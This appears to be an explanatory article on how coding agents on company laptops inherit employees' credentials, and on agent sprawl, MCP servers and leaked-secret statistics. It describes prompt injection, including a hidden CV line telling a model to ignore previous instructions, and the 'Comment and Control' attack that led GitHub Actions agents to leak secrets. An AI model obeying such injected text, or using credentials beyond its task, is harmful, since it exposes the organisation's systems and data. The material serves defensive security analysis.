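# AI agent sprawl: how coding agents on employee laptops inherit user credentials and spread across an organisation

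## What a coding agent is and what agent sprawl means

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is complete. Many coding agents run under an employee's own account on an endpoint, meaning a computer that a person works on, such as a company laptop. Agent sprawl is the growth of agents in an organisation beyond those it has approved, has listed or can oversee.

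*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows laptops, counts a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools for acting on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A script of a few dozen lines can meet these conditions, as can a commercial product. Earlier AI coding tools, by contrast, suggested the next line for the programmer to accept or reject, and chatbots returned text for a person to use.

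### One turn of the loop

A language model cannot open a file or run a command. It receives text and returns text, usually from the provider's servers, and a program on the laptop does everything else. Developers call that program the harness. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness around Anthropic's Claude models. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page of developer documentation, the worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The first turn goes as follows:

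1. The harness sends the model the request, together with standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the input for it. Here the tool is the one that runs commands, and the input is `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests.
3. The harness checks the command against the session's permission settings and, if they allow it, runs the command on the laptop.
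4. The harness adds the output, which reports three failed tests, to the conversation and sends it back to the model.

In the second turn, the model calls tools to read auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and this time all three pass. The model then returns text with no tool call, which ends the loop. One sentence from the person has led to five tool calls, none of which the person specified. Larger requests can lead to dozens, and unless someone sets a limit on turns or spending, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools.

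Whether a person sees a command before it runs depends on the permission mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before each file edit and each command. Recent versions start in Auto mode instead when a developer works in the terminal or in Microsoft's VS Code editor. In Auto mode, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a classifier (a component that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. When a command is blocked, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

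### Accounts, processes and credentials

Operating systems such as Windows and macOS give each person who works on a computer a user account, which determines which files a program may open and which settings it may change. A running program is called a process, and when it starts another process, the new one is its child and normally runs under the same account. When a developer opens a terminal and starts a coding agent, the agent therefore runs as the developer, and every command it issues becomes a child or grandchild process with the same permissions. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

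The user's account controls access on the laptop, but other systems, such as the site that stores the company's code, its databases or its cloud servers, require a credential. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system: a password, a key, a token or a login session. Many of the credentials that developers use are bearer tokens, long strings of characters that work for whoever holds them, from any machine. Any program that can read the file where a token is saved can use the token, even if the person who saved it didn't have that program in mind.

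An agent's reach is everything it could read or change with the credentials available to it. An agent that has only ever fixed tests on a laptop may still have a production database within its reach.

### MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools or data, for example a search of the company's bug reports or a database query. Some MCP servers run remotely, but many are small programs on the same laptop as the agent, which the agent's application starts as child processes.

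Setting up a Model Context Protocol server takes a few minutes. In the project's tutorial, the user adds a short entry to a configuration file of Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. The entry specifies a command, a software package to fetch and the folders that the server may open. After a restart, the application launches the server automatically whenever it opens. The project warns users that the server has their account's permissions and can perform any file operation they could do by hand.

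An agent can also take these steps itself. It can install a package, write an MCP server, add one to a configuration file, or write a script and schedule it to run each night. The results are artefacts, which are things an agent creates that outlast the session.

### Prompt injection

Everything an agent reads enters the same conversation as the user's request, so the agent can follow text in that material as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. For a coding agent, such a line can be hidden in a web page, a bug report or a file in a project that the developer has just downloaded.

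David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct a comparison with SQL injection that he often heard from other security specialists. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make an attack less likely to succeed by training models to prioritise the user's instructions or by marking outside material as data. Filters for known phrases help less, since an attacker can reword the attack.

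He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do. The worst case, he says, is whatever an attacker could do with direct control of the system's tools, which for a coding agent include the user's command line.

### The agents found on laptops

Command-line agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal window, where the user types requests. Desktop applications offer similar abilities through an ordinary chat window. Claude Desktop has a mode named Cowork for general office tasks, and Canale and Soulis report that tools of this type are spreading from developers to analysts, marketers and managers. Other agents are built into code editors, either as complete editors (Cursor, Windsurf) or as extensions to an existing editor (GitHub Copilot, Cline). These categories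 overlap. A developer can use Claude Code from a terminal, a desktop application or an editor, and the same underlying loop runs in each.

Personal agents such as OpenClaw handle general errands, but researchers at the network company Cisco have pointed out that they too can run commands, read and write files and execute scripts. Some employees also write their own agents. A home-made agent may be just a Python script that calls a model in a loop and runs the commands the model returns. It has no installer or publisher, and often no name that anyone else in the company would recognise.

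Some coding agents, such as one GitHub offers, edit files and run tests on cloud machines rather than on an employee's laptop. They raise different problems from agents that run under an employee's account.

Coding agents are now common among programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarises answers from more than 30,000 people and reports that 66% of the respondents who use AI use coding agents. This figure is a rough indication. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that they are not a random sample. Stack Overflow also groups "coding assistants/agents" together when it reports daily use, so the 66% may include some people whose tools only suggest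 code. The figure also does not separate agents on laptops from agents in the cloud.

### From shadow IT to agent sprawl

Employees have long used hardware, software and online services without the IT department's approval, a practice usually called shadow IT. Canale and Soulis find in the research literature that it arises because departments need tools sooner than central IT can supply them and cloud services have made new tools easy to obtain, and that the people involved rarely mean harm. Some of that literature treats shadow IT as a source of useful ideas that a company should channel. But a company cannot apply security controls to systems it has not listed, or tell which outside firms hold its data. One review of 107 studies concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

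Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval. In its first form it required no installation, because an employee could open a chatbot in a browser tab and paste in a document or some code. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of those who used AI brought their own tools to work. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. The true shares could be higher, because people who conceal their AI use at work may also under-report it in a survey.

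Browser chatbots changed the speed of adoption and the way company data was exposed. With shadow IT, data accumulated in an unapproved system, whereas employees using a chatbot sent it out as text they had selected and pasted. A person still chose what to send and decided what to do with the answer. A company that monitored its web traffic could also see visits to the chatbot's website.

A coding agent selects which files to read, sends their contents to the model and runs the commands the model returns, all with the employee's permissions. It usually reaches the model through an API, sometimes through an intermediary company. If the model runs on the laptop, requests to it need not cross the network. Controls that watch for visits to chatbot websites can miss all of this activity.

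The other change is that an agent can leave more behind. Pasting a document into a chatbot leaves a copy with the provider, but an agent may also leave scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers on the employee's machine. Canale and Soulis call these second-order shadow IT, because an unapproved tool created them rather than an employee. Some of them call a language model and are themselves agents.

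The phrase "agent sprawl" follows the earlier "SaaS sprawl", which means the pile-up of subscriptions to online software. Derek Thompson, a vice-president at the software company Workato, defines agent sprawl in TechRadar's *How to solve agent sprawl* as the "rapid, uncoordinated deployment of AI agents across departments", with different models and rules in each. He proposes coordinating the agents through a central layer of software, the sort of product Workato sells. Thompson describes adoption by departments, but on laptops the adopter is often one person, who may not think of installing a coding tool as deploying anything.

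The definition at the start of this section is wider for that reason, and its three parts do not always occur together. A company may approve Claude Code for all its engineers and keep an accurate list of who has it, but it still has agent sprawl if it does not know which MCP servers those engineers have connected or which scripts the agents have left running.

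## How agents on laptops differ from back-end automation

A company often knows exactly what runs on its servers, even when it does not know which scripts its engineers' agents have left running. A team deploys back-end automation on servers or in the cloud, owns it and leaves it to run unattended. A build system, for example, tests each change to the company's code and publishes the finished software. It signs in to other systems with a service account, which administrators create for a program and can restrict or delete without affecting any person's access.

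An employee can install a coding agent on a laptop without any of these steps. Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* gives a one-line command for installing Claude Code on Windows, `winget install Anthropic.ClaudeCode`. The program then runs in the user's terminal. The table describes the usual arrangement in each setting.

| | Back-end automation | Coding agent on a laptop |
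|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | The team that owns it, often through a configuration file that colleagues review | The employee, often with one command |
| Whose account it uses | A service account, or a token for one job | The employee's own account |
| Where credentials sit | In a central store that passes them to the job | On the laptop, among the employee's saved logins and keys |
| What triggers it | A schedule or an event, such as a new change to the code | Usually a typed request |
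| How predictable it is | It runs the commands in its definition | The model chooses commands as it goes |
| Who reviews changes | Colleagues review the automation and what it proposes | The employee or a classifier checks actions; colleagues see only what reaches shared systems |
| Where logs go | To a server that the team can read | Mostly to the laptop |
| How to switch it off | The owner disables the job or its account | The employee stops the program; revoking its credentials can also lock the employee out |

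In manual mode, Claude Code requires the employee's approval before its file tools access anything outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved command can still write anywhere the employee's account can.

A laptop agent can act without someone typing a prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's channels feature can push test results, alerts and messages from other systems into a running session, so that the agent reacts while the user is away. Such a session responds to events much as a server job does, but it still runs under the employee's account.

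The gap in predictability is wider. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports data collected from customers' endpoints by BeyondTrust, a security company that sells a product for controlling agents. Over four weeks, about 132,000 prompts led coding agents to request about 1.28 million shell commands, nearly ten per prompt, though some of those commands may never have run.

Logs from laptop agents and back-end automation are stored in different places and can be read by different people. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that the files local agents leave behind can reveal what the user was working on and which outside systems were involved. That makes them useful to both intruders and investigators. Security software on the laptop keeps its own record, but Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that some agent activity is indistinguishable from ordinary use or from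 the work of an attacker.

### One dependency update in both settings

Most programs rely on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people maintain and regularly update. To adopt a new version, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's repository (its store of code). Tests and colleagues can check the change before anyone merges it.

Suppose that a team automates this on GitHub, the site that stores its code. GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, follows workflows, which are files in the repository that list what to run and when. The job then goes like this:

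1. An engineer adds a workflow that looks for a new version of one package every Monday. Colleagues can review the file as they would any other code.
2. On Monday, GitHub starts the job and creates a token for it. That token, GitHub explains, covers only the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. On GitHub's own machines it can last six hours at most.
3. The job runs the listed commands, saves the change on a separate branch and opens a pull request under a bot's name, `github-actions[bot]`.
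4. The tests on that pull request wait until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) gives the reason: workflows may have access to sensitive information, and generated code should not set them off automatically.
5. A colleague reads the change and merges it.

GitHub also offers a ready-made tool for the task, Dependabot. A team turns it on by adding a configuration file to the repository. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot version updates*, it pauses automatically if the maintainers stop responding to its pull requests. Its access is narrower still. When Dependabot triggers a workflow, the workflow receives a read-only token and none of the repository's ordinary secrets, the stored passwords and keys that other runs can use. GitHub's *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows* adds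 that rerunning such a workflow by hand does not raise its privileges, even if the person who reruns it has more.

A coding agent on a laptop uses the employee's own credentials. An engineer types "update the date library and open a pull request", and the agent installs the new version, runs the tests, rewrites whatever broke and pushes the result with the engineer's saved login. No workflow file describes the job, so colleagues have nothing to review in advance, and the agent may do it differently next month.

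The agent on the laptop uses the engineer's saved login rather than a token issued for the task. That login may cover every repository the engineer can open, and it stays valid after the pull request is finished. This matters especially for a dependency update, because many packages run their own scripts during installation. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for how agents should prove their identity, lists a compromised install script among the threats to an agent's credentials, since it runs with the same user privileges as the agent. On the build server, the same script would find a token for one repository, plus any secrets the workflow had passed to the job.

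GitHub also doesn't pause before testing this pull request, because it carries the engineer's name rather than a bot's. The tests start at once with the secrets they normally receive. GitHub treats its own cloud-hosted Copilot agent as a bot and pauses its workflows, although a repository's administrators can turn the pause off (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

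If a repository requires a second person's approval, GitHub enforces that rule whether the change comes from a back-end bot or an agent on a laptop. Review is slightly stricter when the agent uses an engineer's login, because GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, whereas an engineer can approve one that a bot opened. But an agent with an engineer's login can also approve colleagues' work. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that prevents GitHub Actions from approving pull requests, so that nobody could use automation to get around review. The setting does not affect an agent that approves with an engineer's login, because GitHub records the approval as the engineer's.

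Stopping an agent on a laptop also differs from stopping a back-end workflow. The team can disable the workflow, and its token will expire within hours anyway. The engineer can close the agent, but the login remains, and cancelling it also cancels the engineer's own access. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud* notes that if someone signed in to GitHub's command-line tool through a browser, revoking the resulting token also signs that tool out on their machines.

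### Why identity systems have no category for a laptop agent

Companies usually manage access with systems built for two kinds of account: user accounts for employees and service accounts for software. An employee has a manager and an employment record, signs in with a password and often a second check on a phone, and loses access on leaving the company. A service account has an owner, a stated purpose and, ideally, only the permissions that purpose needs. Because it can't respond to a phone prompt, it authenticates with a stored key or through workload identity. Under workload identity, the platform running a program confirms its identity, and the program receives a short-lived credential instead of storing a permanent one.

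If a company counts a laptop agent as part of the engineer who runs it, the sign-in check happens when the engineer logs in, perhaps hours before the agent starts. The agent then uses the sessions that are already open. Its permissions cover the engineer's whole job, although its task may need only one repository. An access review lists the engineer but not the agent.

Treating the agent as a service account works no better. Someone would have to define its purpose and choose permissions to match, but the same agent may fix a test in the morning and query a database in the afternoon. The agent also has no account of its own. Ganesan observes that agents sign in to services designed "for human users or for traditional workloads", and that those services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's.

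Ganesan judges that workload identity fits developers' laptops poorly and doesn't account for a human approver. On a server, the platform starts each program from a known definition, which gives it a basis for confirming the program's identity. On a laptop, the agent, the browser and every script start under the engineer's account, so they can all look like the engineer to other systems. One proposed solution is to give each agent its own identity.

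### Agents as declared server workloads

The same coding agents can also run under the controls used on servers. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform built for this, which comes with ready-made images of Claude Code and Codex. A team defines each agent's instructions, model, MCP servers, secrets and resource limits in Terraform, a tool for describing servers and services in text files. Colleagues can review the definition before it takes effect, and the team can return to an earlier version if a change goes wrong.

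Agyn starts an agent only when a user sends a message. Each instance serves one user and task on Kubernetes, which runs programs in isolated containers across a group of servers. The instance gets its own cryptographic identity, which internal services use to identify the calling agent, and policies block its access to any service the team has not explicitly allowed. By default, Agyn stops the instance after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. It keeps the files and conversation, so a new instance can continue the work when the user sends another message.

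Agyn also keeps secrets separate from the agent. Each MCP server runs in its own container with its own files, and the platform puts a secret only into the container that needs it, usually the MCP server's. The agent can query a database through the server without ever holding the database password. On a laptop, the agent and the MCP server usually both run under the employee's account.

Benkovich and Valkov say that this design prevents even a compromised model from leaking credentials or reaching unauthorised services. Their evidence is a feature comparison with four rival platforms, drawn up by Agyn's own developers, and they report no attempt to attack the system. A misled agent could still misuse any service its policies permit, and hard spending limits are unfinished. Under this design, users can start any number of instances, but each one traces back to a written definition.

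Such a platform does not stop an engineer from also installing Claude Code locally. Anthropic recommends a local session for work that needs the user's own configuration, tools or environment.

### How far the contrast holds

Service accounts often have much broader access than the one in the example above. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a software consultancy's warning to its clients, describes teams that carefully decide what a new agent may do and then install it inside an old application. The agent runs as that application, so it can use everything that the application's service account and keys have gained access to over the years. Build systems can also end up with overly broad access. Adding `permissions: write-all` to a workflow file replaces GitHub's narrow defaults with write access across all permission scopes. In 2022, GitHub made it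 possible to stop automation from approving pull requests, but it continued to count those approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

Some server platforms for agents also lack Agyn's separation. Benkovich and Valkov say that the open-source platform kagent puts the credentials for the language model in the agent's own environment, where a misled agent might read them.

In a case from April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested three agents that run inside GitHub Actions: a security reviewer from Anthropic, a version of Google's Gemini CLI, and GitHub's Copilot agent. In their attack, which they called "Comment and Control", text that an outsider wrote on GitHub misled each agent into revealing secrets through GitHub itself, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt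 Injection*. For two of the three agents, the attack required no action by the victim. All three companies confirmed the findings, and GitHub classed the one in its agent as a known architectural limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the companies paid the researchers but issued no public advisories, which left some users unaware of the risk.

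Guan's explanation is that the agents had powerful tools and valuable secrets in the same place where they read text from strangers. This applies equally to a laptop. Moving an agent to a server changes none of this, and a build system's secrets may give access to more of a company's production systems than one engineer's login does.

On a server, owners can make repairs in one place. If a team removes a secret from the workflow or gives a reviewing agent fewer tools, the change applies to every later run. Owners do not always use this opportunity. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded by blocking one tool, and Guan objected that a security reviewer should have only the tools it needs. On laptops, the same kind of repair has to reach every employee's machine and settings, including the settings of agents that the company has never listed.

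A coding agent on a laptop can also reach the secrets used by back-end automation. GitHub (2026) describes recent attacks in which intruders used stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious workflows, which then took secrets from the build system. An agent could do the same if it holds an engineer's token with permission to change workflows, even if none of the secrets is on the laptop. Since July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs until a collaborator with write access approves them in a logged-in web session, so a token alone cannot approve them. This protection covers only public repositories, and most company code is private.

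### Sessions that cross between laptop and cloud

Some products let engineers move a task between a laptop and a back-end machine. Typing `claude --cloud` in a terminal starts a session that runs, by default, on a virtual machine managed by Anthropic. Anthropic limits that machine's network access, logs the session's operations and keeps the GitHub credential outside the machine. A proxy adds the credential to traffic bound for GitHub and rejects attempts to delete a branch. The engineer's local settings stay on the laptop and don't apply to the session.

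A session may still inherit the engineer's access to GitHub. If the engineer connects through the Claude GitHub App, the session can work in a private repository only if someone has installed the app there. If the engineer instead runs the `/web-setup` command, Claude Code sends the token from GitHub's command-line tool to Anthropic, and sessions that the engineer starts can use every repository the token covers. Anthropic leaves this command off for company plans until an account owner enables it. Once it is on, a session can have the isolated machine and central logs of a server job but also one employee's full access to GitHub.

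Work can also return to the laptop. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* describes a `--teleport` option that copies a cloud session's branch and entire conversation to the terminal, where the agent continues locally. If the agent had read a prompt injection in the cloud, the hostile text would now be in the context of an agent with the laptop's credentials. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, can move work the other way. According to Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web*, a command typed partway through a local session summarises the conversation and continues the task in a cloud sandbox.

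The interface does not reliably show whether an agent is running on a laptop or in the cloud. Claude Code's Remote Control, for example, lets a user direct the agent from a browser or phone, much as in a cloud session, but every command runs directly on the laptop rather than in a virtual machine.

An employee can also create back-end automation from the laptop. After connecting GitHub with `/web-setup`, they can use `/schedule` to set up recurring tasks that run in the cloud even when the laptop is closed. No team deployed these tasks, and their GitHub access may be a copy of one engineer's login. A company that lists its automation by asking each team what it owns could easily miss them.

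## How an agent comes to hold its user's access

Unlike a scheduled cloud task, a coding agent on a laptop doesn't need a copy of the engineer's GitHub login, because it runs where the login is saved. Nobody has to grant it access, and usually nobody lists the credentials it has received. Ganesan gives a typical set: an SSH key (which signs the user in to servers and code hosts), a GitHub token, a saved cloud provider profile, and a token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

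### From the user's login to the agent's commands

The agent runs under the engineer's account and receives this access through the ordinary behaviour of the operating system, in four steps:

1. The engineer logs in to the laptop and opens a terminal. The terminal starts a shell, the program that reads typed commands, and the shell runs a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, where `~` stands for the user's home folder. Many developers use that file to set environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a process receives when it starts. Some of them contain keys and tokens.
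2. The engineer types `claude`. The operating system starts the agent and gives it a copy of the shell's environment variables.
3. The agent opens files. It can read nearly everything that the engineer can.
4. The agent runs a command. The command receives the same variables, unless the harness removes some, and so does any process that it starts.

The harness itself may use a credential it receives this way. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, if the shell has set `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, Claude Code can use that key instead of the user's subscription for its requests to the model. It asks the user once before doing so in an interactive session, but always uses the key in non-interactive mode, which suits scripts. An engineer who saved the key months ago for another program may not expect Claude Code to use it.

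A harness can also filter what it passes to the commands it starts. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a Codex setting that controls which variables those commands receive, with a filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter applies to names, so it would miss a database address that contains a password if the variable were called `DATABASE_URL`. Claude Code has an optional setting that strips credentials from the processes it starts. Neither setting removes credential files from the disk.

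The agent can access those files in more than one way. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code has no file restrictions configured when first installed. Its built-in tools read, search and edit files inside the Claude Code process, while its shell commands run as separate processes that can open the same files. The university cautions that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Local MCP servers can also give the agent access, and Anthropic notes that the sandbox for shell commands does not cover those servers.

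### Secrets the agent can read

Some credentials are stored in files as plain text. A project often has a `.env` file with the passwords and keys its program needs. Amazon's cloud tools keep keys in a credentials file in the home folder, SSH keeps private keys in its own folder, and GitHub's command-line tool may save its token in a settings file.

When an agent reads one of these files, the secret enters the conversation. The harness sends it to the model's provider with the rest of the text, and a copy may stay in the session's record on the laptop. If the secret is a bearer token, anyone who obtains either copy can use it. An agent may come across a secret without looking for it, for example when it opens the `.env` file to find out why a program cannot connect to its database.

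Claude Code's own login shows how much the storage varies between operating systems:

- On macOS, Claude Code stores its keys and tokens in the Keychain, the system's encrypted store for passwords. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* adds that it falls back to a file, `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, when the Keychain is unavailable.
- On Linux, it uses that file from the start, with permissions set to 0600. This code means that only the account that owns the file can read or change it.
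- On Windows, it uses a file that takes on the access controls of the user's profile folder.

The 0600 setting keeps out other people's accounts on the same computer, but not programs that the owner runs, including the agent. Netwrix, a security company, also found that under the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, a credentials file on the Windows side can end up with permissions of 0777. Those permissions place no restriction on who may read or change the file. Netwrix examined 14 popular AI tools and found that most of their credentials were in plain-text files at easily guessed locations in the user's home folder.

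### Sessions the agent can use without seeing the secret

Other credentials never appear as text, but a coding agent can still use them. One example is a private key held in memory by an SSH agent, a small program that has nothing to do with AI. When the user connects to a server, the server sends a challenge, and the SSH agent signs it with the key. The program making the connection receives the signature but not the key. A coding agent that runs `git push` can use the SSH agent just as the user does, because the request comes from the same account.

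Logged-in command-line tools work in a similar way. An engineer may have signed in to the code host, the cloud provider and the company's server cluster that morning, and each tool keeps its session open for hours or longer. When the agent calls one of these tools, the tool supplies the engineer's credential.

An agent can also gain the user's access through browser sessions, even to services that have no command-line tool. A website identifies a returning user by a cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends with every request. An agent with a tool that controls the engineer's own browser can act on every site where the engineer is logged in, which might include the payroll system or the customer database.

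Keeping a secret in an encrypted store or an SSH agent makes it harder to copy and use on another machine, but a coding agent can still use the access on the laptop. The coding agent can sometimes read the secret too. For example, GitHub's command-line tool has a command that prints its token, and if the agent runs it, the token appears as ordinary text in the conversation.

### Access the user grants to the agent directly

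Users also give agents access on purpose, usually by connecting them to a service. The better way to do this is through OAuth, a standard in which the user approves the connection on the service's own website and the service issues a token for it. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), correctly implemented OAuth gives an MCP server a short-term credential with limited permissions.

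Many services do not support OAuth, so many MCP servers need an API key from the user, a long string that identifies the caller and often never expires. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that most servers receive these keys in the command that starts them or in environment variables, often with values from a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, the Postgres database and GitLab all worked this way in April 2025.

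Setup instructions lead users to the same arrangement. Anthropic documents a command that connects Claude Code to Airtable, an online database service, with the API key typed in the command. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes popular guides that put credentials directly into the configuration file, such as a key for the design program Figma or a full database address with its username and password. Claude Code can also read server definitions from a file in the project folder, which a team can check into its repository so that everyone uses the same servers. Any key typed into that file is then shared with the whole team.

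Access granted directly to an agent, even through OAuth, can become a readable secret. SecretSpec reports on a Linux machine where Claude Code 2.1.257 was connected to several remote MCP servers. The access tokens for those servers were in plain text in the same file as Claude Code's own login. Even if each token had narrow permissions, a program that could read the file would have every token.

### Reach and excess

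An agent's reach is the union of what all its credentials permit. Write P(c) for the set of actions that a credential c allows, such as "read this repository" or "delete that server", and count the user's login to the laptop as one of the credentials. For an agent with credentials c₁ to cₙ:

reach = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)

A task needs only some of these actions. If N is the set it needs, the rest is the excess:

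excess = reach − N

An agent's reach is the union of what its credentials allow, so adding a credential can't reduce it. Removing one may change nothing, since another may allow the same actions. An engineer who deletes a GitHub token from a `.env` file has not reduced the agent's reach if GitHub's command-line tool is still logged in with the same permissions.

An agent can also use one credential to get others. A cluster login may let it read passwords stored in the cluster, and one of those may open a database that no file on the laptop mentions. Finding everything the agent can reach would mean adding every credential that the existing ones can fetch, and repeating until no new ones turned up. In GitGuardian's data from its customers, 28% of the incidents in which a secret leaked inside a company came entirely from chat, task-tracking and documentation tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence.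 An agent with a connector for searching the company's chat can search for credentials there.

Even a complete list of permitted actions would not show every risk, because two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. For example, reading a private repository and commenting on a public one are both normal work, but an agent that can do both can publish private code.

Access can also be excessive because it lasts too long. Ganesan lists over-broad scope as one of four recurring faults in how agents sign in, and counts credentials that far outlast their task as an example. A token that an engineer creates for one afternoon's work may stay in a configuration file for years, available to every later session.

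How much excess access an agent has depends much more on which credentials it holds than on how many. In early 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in workspaces that users of the personal agent OpenClaw had made public. One, a token for the online notebook Notion, gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation. Another gave full control of a financial start-up's server cluster.

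### An invented example: one failing test

Suppose an engineer at a payments company asks a coding agent to fix one failing test. The company and its figures are invented, but the types of credentials are common. The engineer starts the agent in the terminal without preparing anything for it.

| Credential on the laptop | How the agent can use it | What it permits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
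| The engineer's login to the laptop | The agent runs under it | Read and change every file in the home folder; run any program | Read and change one project folder; run the tests |
| Code-host token | A logged-in command-line tool supplies it | Read and change 140 repositories | Nothing, or one branch of one repository if the agent is to open a pull request |
| Cloud profile | The agent can read it in a file | Read customers' uploaded documents; create and delete test servers | Nothing |
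| Cluster login | A logged-in command-line tool supplies it | Restart live services; read the passwords stored for them | Nothing |
| Package-publishing token | The agent can read it in a file | Release new versions of six packages that other teams install | Nothing |

To make the fix, the agent runs the test, reads two files, changes a line and runs the test again. It uses none of the four company credentials.

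Any access not listed in the table's last column is excess. The agent could publish a package or restart the service that takes customers' payments, although the task involves neither. It could also use the cluster login to get the live database's password, which an inventory of the laptop's files would miss because the password is not stored there.

The test command also has this access, as do the packages that the project's code loads. They would have it even if the engineer ran the test by hand, which is one reason some people doubt that the agent changes anything.

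If the engineer had first signed out of the cluster and moved the publishing token to the build system, the agent would have fixed the test in the same way with much less access. But the engineer would have had to think of this before typing a ten-second request, and then sign in again before next working on the cluster.

### How many credentials researchers have found

No widely circulated study measures agent sprawl on a representative sample of company laptops. The available figures come from public code and one large credential theft, so they cover only part of the problem.

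The most quoted figures about MCP servers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Tal Skverer is a researcher at Astrix, which sells tools for managing the credentials of programs and agents. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Skverer's team combined many queries, for example by programming language or by the name of Claude Desktop's configuration file. They collected 5,205 repositories and downloaded each one's README, which explains what a project does and how to set it up. They then used a language model to identify from each README whether the project was a real MCP server, what type of credential it used and how the user was meant to supply it.

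The model classed 88% of the servers as needing credentials. It classed 53% of all the servers as relying on static API keys or personal access tokens, which rarely change, and 8.5% as using OAuth. It could not identify the credential type for another 26.4%. Among the servers with an identified type, roughly six in seven used static keys or tokens. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables.

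The headline figure of 5,200 servers is too high, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves around 3,600. Skverer also doubts the 88%, because the model probably misjudged some servers when it had to answer yes or no. Skverer reports no comparison of the model's answers with a human reading. The sample leans towards projects with many GitHub stars. A README shows how the developer expects people to supply a key, which may not be how a careful company does it. None of these faults seems large enough to reverse the gap between 53% and 8.5%, but OAuth was spreading when the study appeared in October 2025, so its share may be higher now.

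Servers that need no credentials may also be harmful. Skverer notes that some of them, such as those that open files or control a browser, work locally with the user's own permissions.

GitGuardian looks for leaked credentials by scanning every public change to code on GitHub, about 1.94 billion in 2025, for text that looks like a password, key or token. It recognises many services' keys by their format, uses machine learning for the rest, and discards likely false alarms. Where it can, it tests whether a secret still works. In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when detected.

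The 8.8% is a minimum because GitGuardian cannot test every kind of credential, and a password for a database inside a company's network may work there but fail from outside. The total of 24,008 is fewer than one in a thousand of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025. The company does not say how many MCP configuration files it examined, so the figures give no rate per file. The count also excludes files that stayed on laptops or in private repositories.

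The kinds of working secret matter as much as the number. According to GitGuardian, 19.2% were Google API keys and about a third were keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which search or collect web pages. Someone who finds a search key can run up a bill for its owner, but usually can't open company records with it. Another 14%, or roughly 300, were PostgreSQL database addresses that included the login.

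An agent on a company laptop works mostly in private repositories, which are more likely than public ones to contain secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and in 5.6% of the public ones, though its customers' repositories may not be typical.

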